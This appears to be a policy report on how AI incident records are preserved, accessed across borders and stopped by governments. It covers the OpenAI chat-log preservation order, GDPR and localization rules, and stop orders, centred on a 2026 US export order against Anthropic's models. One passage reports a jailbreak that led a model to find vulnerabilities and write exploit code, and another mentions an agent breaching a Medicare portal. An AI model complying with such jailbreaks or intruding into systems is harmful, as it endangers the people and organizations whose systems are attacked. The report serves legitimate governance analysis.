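| Voluntary disclosure by American providers | Yes for account and connection records; for contents, only through an American authority in an emergency |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Only if it has the power to investigate serious crime and its government lets it use the agreement |
| e-Evidence Regulation | Only if national law makes it a criminal investigator, normally with approval from a judge or prosecutor |

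Under the EU–US treaty on mutual legal assistance, in force since 2010, an authority can ask for help only if it is investigating conduct with a view to prosecuting it or referring it to prosecutors. The treaty also lets the receiving state use evidence to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security. A prosecutor who obtained an agent's log could therefore share it with a regulator that was trying to stop a second attack, but the treaty would not generally allow the regulator to keep the log for research into AI failures.

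A regulator may do better with its own powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine those that refuse. The Office doesn't need a suspect, and American law would probably not stop an operator from handing over its own internal agent's log. The ban on disclosing contents still covers customers' conversations, and no international agreement lifts it for a safety regulator. If the operator has no staff, assets or legal representative in a regulator's country, that regulator has little means of enforcing a demand for either kind of record.

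## Keeping, deleting and moving the records of an incident

Operators delete many records after a few weeks, partly to comply with privacy law, so the records of an incident may be gone before an investigator gets a valid order for them. A court that orders an operator to stop deleting records may put it in breach of another country's rules. Records that survive may be in a country that restricts sending them abroad, even to the operator's own engineers.

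### What investigators need and how long it lasts

| Record | What investigators can learn from it | Personal data it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What people asked the system and how it answered | Anything users typed |
| An agent's actions | Which commands it ran, which systems it entered and what it copied | Strangers' records that the agent collected |
| Model version, instructions and safety settings | Whether an update caused the fault, and how to reproduce it | Usually none |
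| Access records | Who used the system, changed it or switched it off | Names, accounts and internet addresses of customers and staff |

In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) listed letters to a partner and questions about immigration status and household finances among the things people bring to ChatGPT. An investigator who requests the log of the hour when a fault occurred will therefore receive many private details unrelated to the fault.

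The model version is easy to lose. Operators often update a system while it is running, and an engineer rushing to fix a dangerous fault may overwrite the evidence of its cause. The EU AI Act's article on serious incidents forbids a provider, until it has informed the authorities, from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The safest course is to save a copy of the faulty version, with its settings, before repairing the one in use.

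According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. It also removes the inputs and outputs of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, from its logs after 30 days. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts or answers. An order requiring OpenAI to preserve those records would have no effect because it would not have them, and investigators would have to ask the customer.

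An incident can go unnoticed for more than 30 days. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare portal breach 54 days after it happened. The agent was OpenAI's own, so the company still had the records. If a customer had run the agent through the API under the standard 30-day schedule, OpenAI would have deleted the prompts and answers 24 days earlier. Once its postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

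A company may keep records that it cannot easily search. In a May brief, OpenAI (2025) said that it could search the last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations but not older ones, which it compresses and stores elsewhere. Its archive held more than 60 billion records. OpenAI can see only a few details of an archived conversation, such as its date, without decompressing it.

### The ChatGPT log order

The best-documented conflict between preserving and deleting records comes from a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI, partly because they believe ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users. They suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely than others to delete their chats, which would remove relevant evidence.

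In January 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused a request from news organizations to make OpenAI keep everything. But Wang asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users had deleted, and asked for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. The news organizations renewed their request in May, and on the 13th Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied whether a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

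In a letter asking Wang to reconsider, OpenAI (2025) argued that the tens of billions of chats it already kept were enough, and that stopping deletion required significant engineering work. Wang refused on 16 May. In a further *Order* (2025), Wang noted that OpenAI was already taking steps to comply, which answered the question of whether it "can't" or "would not" do so. Wang did not decide whether the deleted chats differed from the others or whether keeping them all was proportionate.

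At a hearing on 27 May, Wang told OpenAI that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), and clarified that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected its objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

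OpenAI made little of the GDPR in its main briefs, although commentators have often described the dispute as a clash with that law. The May brief contained a short passage on privacy laws around the world but did not name the GDPR. In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that keeping the chats would serve no useful purpose, that the burden was disproportionate and that the order rested on false accusations, but it did not object on the basis of foreign law. On its public page, OpenAI addressed the question of whether the order violated the GDPR by saying only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

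The judges therefore never had to decide whether European law forbade OpenAI to keep the chats, or weigh European interests against US interests. OVHcloud had at least given the Canadian court official French letters naming the statute it would break. An operator that wants a court to consider a foreign duty to delete data should identify the provision, the affected records and the penalty in its first response.

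MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Wang approved a plan to sample some of the chats marked for deletion. The two sides then negotiated an agreement to end the general duty, and Wang approved it on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

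The European exclusion does not cover accounts linked to 89 website domains that the news organizations had listed, including two in Spain and two in Britain. OpenAI agreed to continue preserving logs from those accounts, wherever the requests came from.

### What the GDPR allows when a foreign court wants data kept

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can have their personal data erased in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs it. Article 5 forbids companies from keeping identifiable data longer than necessary, even if nobody asks them to delete it. Campbell, writing on an American law review's blog, concludes that the New York order directly conflicted with both articles.

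That conclusion depends on the scope of two exceptions. One lets a company refuse erasure if a legal obligation requires it to keep the data, but the obligation must come from EU or national law, so an American order does not qualify. The lawyer Nathalie Moreno, quoted by Campbell, says that US discovery orders, "standing alone, cannot lawfully justify retention".

Article 17 also lets a company keep data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and this exception is not limited to claims in European courts. In 2009, European data protection authorities advised that a company should keep data relevant to a specific American lawsuit until the case is over, but warned against storing data indiscriminately in case someone sues. A company still needs a legal basis to store the data, which would usually be its legitimate interests, weighed against the interests of the people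 the data is about.

The New York order fits this exception poorly because it covered so much. The news organizations' own estimates implied that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations involved their content, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. It is hard to argue that the rest were necessary for a legal claim. The news organizations could answer that nobody knows which conversations matter until someone has searched them, and that deletion is irreversible. That argument would justify keeping everything for the few weeks a search takes, but it becomes less convincing after several months.

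Keeping the records of an AI incident is usually easier to justify, because investigators can ask for the logs of one model or agent over a few days and the operator can explain why it needs them. The operator should keep the data out of ordinary use while it holds them. OpenAI stored the New York data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, which resembles restriction of processing under the GDPR.

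A European order is a firmer legal basis for keeping European records than an American one. An authority in Germany, for example, can order preservation under German law, which brings the data within the exception for legal obligations. American investigators can request such an order through the Budapest Convention's 24/7 network. In a criminal case within the EU, an e-Evidence preservation order can also bring the data within the exception. The operator then keeps the same files for the same period, without having to choose between two countries' laws.

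### Settling the conflict by region

The October agreement came 149 days after the first order. A European chat that OpenAI was due to erase on 13 May could therefore have stayed in storage almost five months longer than its user expected before the agreement allowed OpenAI to delete it.

The October terms show that OpenAI could separate the logs by region. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan read the exclusion as a concession to privacy law, though the agreement gives no reason for it. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. An operator with such controls could propose a regional split on the first day.

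But the split worked in New York because the news organizations did not need the European chats. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they could estimate that from a sample of users elsewhere. An AI incident may leave only one relevant log. If a system gives a patient in Munich a dangerous dose recommendation, excluding Europe would mean deleting the evidence. A regional split then also needs an authority in the excluded region to preserve the records there.

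The place where a request originates is also an imperfect test of whose law applies. Under the October terms, OpenAI could delete the chats of an American tourist in Paris but had to keep those of a Parisian visiting New York. A German hospital might send its requests through a server in Virginia, which would make them look American. The agreement also made no exception for countries such as Brazil, whose privacy law gives people a right to deletion too. An agreement between the two sides may be enough for a lawsuit, but it does not bind regulators elsewhere.

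### Viewing logs from another country

During an incident, the engineers who understand a system may be thousands of miles from its logs, and the law often treats viewing a log from another country the same as exporting it. Data localization laws require data to be stored or processed inside a country, or restrict sending it out. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2025) argues that governments increasingly demand "data localization squared", under which local companies must also own and run the servers. France's cybersecurity agency, for example, requires certain cloud providers to be immune from non-EU law.

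| Rule | Does viewing from abroad count as sending data out? | Route in an emergency | Possible within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Yes, if the viewer works for a separate company, such as a foreign parent | A contract or framework already in place; otherwise narrow exceptions | Usually, if the operator prepared |
| China: data export rules | Yes | An exemption to protect life, health or property | Yes for personal information; no for "important data" |
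| India: CERT-In's log rule | The rule does not restrict viewing | None needed | Yes |
| US: bulk sensitive data rule | Yes, if the viewer has certain ties to a listed country | A license from the Justice Department | Unlikely |

**European Union.** When an engineer at a California parent company opens logs of personal data held by its Irish subsidiary, the data is transferred to the United States. To make such transfers lawful, the two companies can sign standard contractual clauses beforehand, or the parent can certify under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. Either can cover both urgent maintenance and routine work. Belonging to the same corporate group may not be enough. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) recounts that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards. The authority rejected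 Uber's argument that it didn't need them because its European and American companies jointly controlled the data.

If the operator has made no such arrangement, the GDPR's exceptions are narrower than their names suggest. The vital interests exception applies only when the people whose data is being transferred cannot consent. It would not cover a log of 5,000 users who are able to consent, even if reading that log could save someone else's life. The exception for legal claims extends to proceedings before regulators, but the transfer must be occasional and necessary. European regulators advise companies to consider anonymized data first, then data with the names replaced by codes, and to send identifiable data only if neither is enough. An engineer trying to repair a fault could not rely on this exception because the engineer is not pursuing a legal claim.

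When an employee of an EU company opens its files on a business trip abroad, European regulators do not count this as a transfer. An engineer from the Irish subsidiary who is visiting California can therefore read the log without a transfer contract, though the company must still keep the log secure. A transfer contract is required before an employee of the parent company in the same office can read it.

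**China.** Chander notes that many companies must pass a government security assessment before they can send data out of China. Under rules from March 2024, companies need the assessment to export "important data", which covers matters such as national security and the economy. They also need it if, in a year, they export personal information on at least a million people or sensitive information on at least 10,000. The review can take 45 working days after the regulator accepts the application. Official guidance treats remote access from abroad as an export.

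In an emergency, the same rules exempt a company from the review if sending personal information abroad is truly necessary to protect someone's life, health or property. An engineer in California could therefore examine the records of patients in Shanghai who are receiving wrong doses. The exemption does not cover important data, which could include details of a power grid that an AI agent has disrupted. It also does not replace the separate approval that companies need before giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts.

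India's CERT-In requires companies to keep their computer system logs for a rolling 180 days within Indian jurisdiction, but its guidance allows storage abroad if the company can produce the logs within a reasonable time. The rule is meant to ensure that Indian investigators can get the logs, and it does not prevent foreign engineers from seeing them. It also gives the operator a reason under Indian law not to delete the logs for 180 days, six times OpenAI's standard retention period of 30 days.

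India's rules on payment data are stricter. Since 2018, the central bank has required payment companies to store this data only in India. They may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day. If an operator's agent handles Indian payments, the foreign copy could therefore be gone before the operator's engineers abroad notice a fault, and they would have to work from the records in India.

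A U.S. Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts access to Americans' sensitive data by people and companies linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It applies to large collections, such as health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans, and to certain government-related data in any quantity. An American operator's engineer who lives in Munich can normally view logs containing such data, but a colleague who lives in Shanghai can do so only under security requirements that in practice block access to readable, identifiable data.

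The rule has no general exception for emergencies. The Justice Department can grant a license, but it aims to answer applications within 45 days, which is too slow for an incident. An operator that relies on a night shift in China to monitor its systems should therefore find out before an incident which American logs that shift may open.

### Working on the evidence without moving it

The simplest alternative to moving the logs is to preserve them where they are. The operator makes a copy that nobody can alter and computes its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The operator can send the hash to investigators abroad within minutes, since it does not reveal what the logs contain. If the investigators later obtain the file, they can use the hash to check that it has not changed.

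A hash cannot show that the log was complete or accurate when the operator copied it. Freezing a log also does not let anyone abroad read it, so it helps more with a later investigation than with stopping an ongoing fault. The copy is still exposed to events in the host country, including police seizure and physical damage, such as that from the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. A second copy in another building would help, and some governments go further by using data embassies, which are sites abroad that the host state agrees to protect.

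**Sending the analysis to the data.** Investigators can send a program or a list of questions to where the logs are stored and receive only the results. After a suspected dosing fault, they might ask how many of one model version's recommendations exceeded a safe limit, and when. Totals that identify nobody fall outside the GDPR, but a small total can identify someone if, for example, a hospital treated only one patient with a rare drug that night. A local reviewer should therefore check the results before releasing them. China could also class some statistics as important data even if they describe no individual.

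OpenAI proposed something similar in the New York case, after the news organizations demanded all 20 million chats in the sample. It offered to hand over the chats that contained chosen search terms or runs of words matching their articles. For the rest, it would provide only the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations by type. OpenAI pointed out that both sides had used these methods elsewhere in the case. Wang rejected the proposal, and in January 2026 Stein upheld the order to produce all the chats with identifying details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported that Stein found Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats.

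Later events in the case suggest that the main weakness of this method is its dependence on the operator to describe what it can search. In July 2026 the news organizations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chats and of concealing search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They alleged that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymized conversations for its own analysis before the lawsuit began, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026). These are one side's accusations, but an operator under investigation for an AI incident would have the same incentive to understate what it can find, so an independent expert should run the search or at least watch it.

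Searches also work best when investigators know what they are looking for, as when a newspaper searches for its own sentences. Investigators cannot write a search term for a fault that nobody has yet imagined, so someone may have to read a sample of raw logs to discover it.

**Removing identities.** An operator can strip names, addresses and account numbers from a log before sending it abroad. OpenAI told the court that its process was not designed to remove private details that do not directly identify anyone, such as medical information or source code. Such details can still identify a person when combined. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

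Redacting more of a log makes it less useful. According to Сизов, the news organizations said that the sample they received in December 2025 was so heavily redacted that the court called it unusable. In an AI incident, the missing detail might be the patient weight that the system misread or the identity of the customer who instructed an agent.

Legal systems also disagree about the effect of removing names from data. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, and the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The American bulk data rule still applies after a company has removed the names. Removing them also takes time. OpenAI began retrieving, decompressing and cleaning its 20 million chats in August 2025 and had not quite finished by 10 December. A log covering one hour of one agent's activity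 would take far less time, especially if the operator stored names separately from the start.

If foreign engineers are not allowed to see a log, vetted local staff can read it and tell the engineers what to repair. For example, the message "version 4.2 confuses milligrams with micrograms" contains no personal data, and the engineers can act on it at once. Staff must be careful with more specific messages, because describing a patient over the telephone discloses the same information as sending the file.

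People with both the clearance and the knowledge are hard to find. A local administrator may be able to copy logs but not to work out why a model has started giving dangerous answers. An operator would need several specialists in each country to have one available at all hours. Microsoft tried a related arrangement in Germany, where a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary acted as trustee for a separate cloud. Microsoft's engineers could see customer data only with the trustee's permission and under its supervision. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018 and closed it in 2021.

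Local staff may not satisfy a government that distrusts the parent company. TikTok offered to keep American users' data on servers in the United States under a plan called Project Texas, but Congress still passed a law in April 2024 that required its Chinese owners to sell the app or face a ban. A government with similar doubts about an AI operator might insist that its own experts examine the logs alongside the company's staff. Those experts would need access and training beforehand, since they could hardly learn an unfamiliar system in the first few hours of an incident.

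## Emergency orders to stop, restrict or keep running a system

Obtaining and reading an incident's records can take weeks, and a government that believes an AI system is dangerous may want it turned off much sooner. It can issue a stop order, an official order to shut down, withdraw or restrict access to the system. The best-documented example is the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which stayed in force for 18 days.

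### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

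| Date, US Eastern Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials |
| 26 June | The department lets selected partners use Mythos again |
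| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

The account of the 90-minute ultimatum comes from an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said the caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The letter arrived almost three hours after the deadline and took effect immediately.

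The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the export control statute, a willful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

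Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It lets the department tell one company, privately and without public consultation, that it now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

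Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the department's export regulations, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. He did not explain in the letter how Fable or Mythos posed that risk.

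The two sides still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described it as making a cyber weapon usable and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration. That is strong evidence that this jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, but it comes from the company with the most to lose from the order, and it does not rule out a worse jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

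Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

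### How a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic did so because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An operator usually knows a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Under the order, an American working in Tokyo could lawfully use Fable but a Canadian student in Boston could not. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have shut out the American and let in the Canadian.

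Business customers are even harder to screen. A company may give hundreds of employees access through one account, and firms that build products on Anthropic's models have users whom Anthropic never sees. Even a good screening tool would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If an operator with 100 million foreign users correctly excluded 99 percent of them, a million would still get through, and the government could treat each one as a violation.

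With more time, Anthropic could have collected proof of citizenship or restricted the models to customers that had checked their own staff. The department's second letter, of 26 June, listed organizations that could use Mythos and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). This removed the need to check each person's nationality. A list like this on the first day could have let some security teams keep their access.

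Officials may never have cared much about nationality. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, points out that they first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, which would have affected Americans too. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that they then turned to export control, which applies to foreigners, because they had no other clear and immediate power. American sanctions law requires a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government make companies supply things. No American agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration acts against dangerous drugs.

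This explanation fits the sequence of events better than the theory that Washington wanted to deprive Europe of the models. The administration may also have been punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year. Nationality is still a poor test of danger. As Christakis also notes, the order applied to a French engineer defending a power grid but not to an American criminal.

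### Effects and reactions abroad

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Next Web article lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organizations that lost access, but also describes ENISA's access as still under discussion a few days earlier.

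The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026)). It then opened talks with Washington. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Several French politicians called for more support for Mistral, a French AI company, and a German member of the European Parliament proposed sharing computing power with countries such as Canada and Britain.

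The public evidence shows that the order caused more alarm than harm. Fable had been available for only three days, so few organizations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Security teams probably lost more, because they had wanted to use the models to find and fix flaws before attackers did. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for two years could do much more harm.

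### Is answering a prompt an export?

The department had long treated software code and technical data as things a company can export. But Anthropic's users receive neither the model weights nor the code. They send a question to a server and get an answer. As Tech Policy Press observes, export law developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item, and it is hard to apply to a service that anyone can call at any time.

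American export regulations cover sending an item out of the country. They also cover "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country, which is known as a deemed export. The government's case is easiest when a foreign engineer is given access to the weights, and harder for foreigners without that access. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the weights the best fit for export control because they are the technology itself.

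The department has not published a full defense of its position, so lawyers have had to work out what it might argue. Its best argument is probably that Fable's answers can be exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreigner working instructions for such a tool, the company has arguably exported technology. If Fable's safeguards cannot reliably prevent this, the government could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution. Congress also foresaw letters of this kind, since the 2018 Act gives informing a person that a license is required as an example of an interim control.

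A second argument relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. On this view, access to the answers gradually gives away the technology behind them.

Critics reply that the department's own rules support the opposite conclusion. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 the department said theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and that a dangerous answer nobody has yet requested is only potential. The essay also compares distillation to working backward from a program's object code, the machine-readable version, to its source code. Programmers can sometimes do this, yet the rule on deemed exports leaves out object code. The comparison is most useful for foreigners inside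 the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. As for the argument about answers, the letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item their answers would help someone make.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the technology itself is not transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that already exists.

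Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the consultation that the 2018 Act requires before it treats something as an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk and the criteria for lifting the order.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary users. It is hard to read rules about technology for weapons and military intelligence as requiring a license for every foreigner who wants help with everyday tasks such as cooking. The government's case is much stronger for the model's weights, and it is plausible for particular answers about cyberattacks.

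No court has decided the question in this dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The next operator to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on and will have to comply while it contests the letter.

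In November 2026 the department began regulating some remote computing without answering the question. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule applies the license requirement to the chips, which are plainly goods that a company can export. It is a standing restriction on computing power and would not help an official who wants to stop a particular model immediately.

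### What other governments can order

Other governments have stop powers of their own, with different triggers and limits.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Review | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: "is informed" letter | Risk of military intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Immediate | Narrow; the usual law on challenging agencies does not apply | Foreigners anywhere, and movements of the model abroad |
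| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | Commission considers a measure against a general-purpose model necessary and appropriate | Normally at least 10 working days for the company to respond; faster if urgent | EU courts, which can suspend the measure | The EU market |
| China: rules on AI services and cybersecurity | A serious violation, or one the provider refuses to correct; a major public security incident for network restrictions | No fixed waiting period | Appeal or lawsuit, which normally does not pause the order | Services and networks in China |
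| Australia: critical infrastructure law | A serious incident that affects critical infrastructure and threatens national security, defense, or social or economic stability | Immediate once the minister authorizes it, if consultation would cause a harmful delay | Courts can review legality only | Infrastructure in Australia |

**European Union.** The AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can first evaluate the model and negotiate with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding. Although the measure is formally a request, a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the American letter.

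The European Commission's power depends on where the provider offers the model. It covers a model that serves German customers from computers in Virginia, but probably not one that runs in Frankfurt solely for customers in Brazil. Under a separate power, national authorities can give a company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

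China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes guidelines for generative AI that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. They advise companies to act quickly but do not give officials a new power to switch a system off.

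In China, binding measures from 2023 allow regulators to suspend a generative AI service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it, and to have a foreign service blocked. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities to restrict network traffic in a particular area during a major public security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. Blocking a foreign service protects users in China but does not stop the system elsewhere. If the operator is Chinese, however, officials can order its staff in Beijing to switch off computers in Singapore.

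**Australia.** The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers organizations such as hospitals, banks, power companies and some data centers. When a serious incident affects one of these, the home affairs minister can authorize a senior official to direct a company to take or refrain from an action. The minister must first be satisfied that no other regulatory system offers a practical response, that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, and that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. An authorization lasts up to 20 days, whereas the American letter applied "until further notice". Disobeying a direction can lead to two years in prison.

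The minister could use this power to make an Australian hospital disconnect a faulty AI system, or to make a local data center stop running it. The minister probably could not direct an American operator whose agent attacked the hospital from abroad, because directions apply to companies that own, operate or manage the Australian infrastructure. Australia would have to ask the operator or the US government to act.

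The American power was the fastest of the four in practice and had the weakest connection to the harm it was meant to prevent. The Australian power has the strictest conditions, which make it harder to misuse but also harder to use on an early warning, before a model has done any damage. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* for remedies proportionate to the problem. In the Fable case, the department could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique within days, or to suspend only coding and security tasks. A shutdown is easier to justify when nobody yet knows how far a fault extends.

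### How several orders combine

If governments issue only stop orders, the operator can always comply by shutting everything down, so the orders do not truly conflict. Together, however, they can do more damage than any of the governments intended. Suppose one country forbids an operator to run a model on computers in its territory, and a second forbids it to serve users in its own. Customers in a third country, whom neither government mentioned, may lose the service because their requests normally run on the computers in the first.

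An operator that cannot divide its service has to follow the widest order, so the most restrictive state decides for everyone. That state's power depends on what the operator would lose by ignoring it. The United States could stop Fable worldwide because Anthropic has its headquarters, staff and most valuable assets there. If a country with a few thousand customers issued a similar order, the operator might leave that country instead. So the countries that can decide for everyone are mostly those where the large operators are based.

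Each government also decides when to lift its own order. If the EU had restricted Fable for 40 days from 12 June, European customers would have waited 22 days longer than Americans. A repair that satisfies one regulator may concern another. Anthropic's new filter changed how Fable handled coding requests, and a second government might reasonably want to test the changed version before allowing it back.

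A continuity order requires a company to keep part of a service running, so the company can no longer comply with every order by shutting everything down. In Australia, the responsible minister can require a company to act as well as to refrain from acting, and so could direct a data center to keep supplying a hospital. Under the US Defense Production Act, the government can require a company to give priority to a government contract. If another country has ordered the operator to stop the same model everywhere, including for that hospital or contract, no technical measure will let the operator comply with both orders.

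Most continuity duties, though, bind the hospital or bank rather than the operator of the AI system. A bank must keep its payments working, but its regulator does not usually care which model detects fraud, so the bank can comply by switching to another model or to human staff. After the June order, the law firm Baker McKenzie advised companies to plan for suddenly losing a model and to consider using several, though it acknowledged that this could be costly. A backup from another American operator would not help if the US government restricted both.

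An official who cares about the patients should therefore issue an order to "keep the dosing service available" rather than to "keep version 5 running," because the first wording lets an older model or a pharmacist take over.

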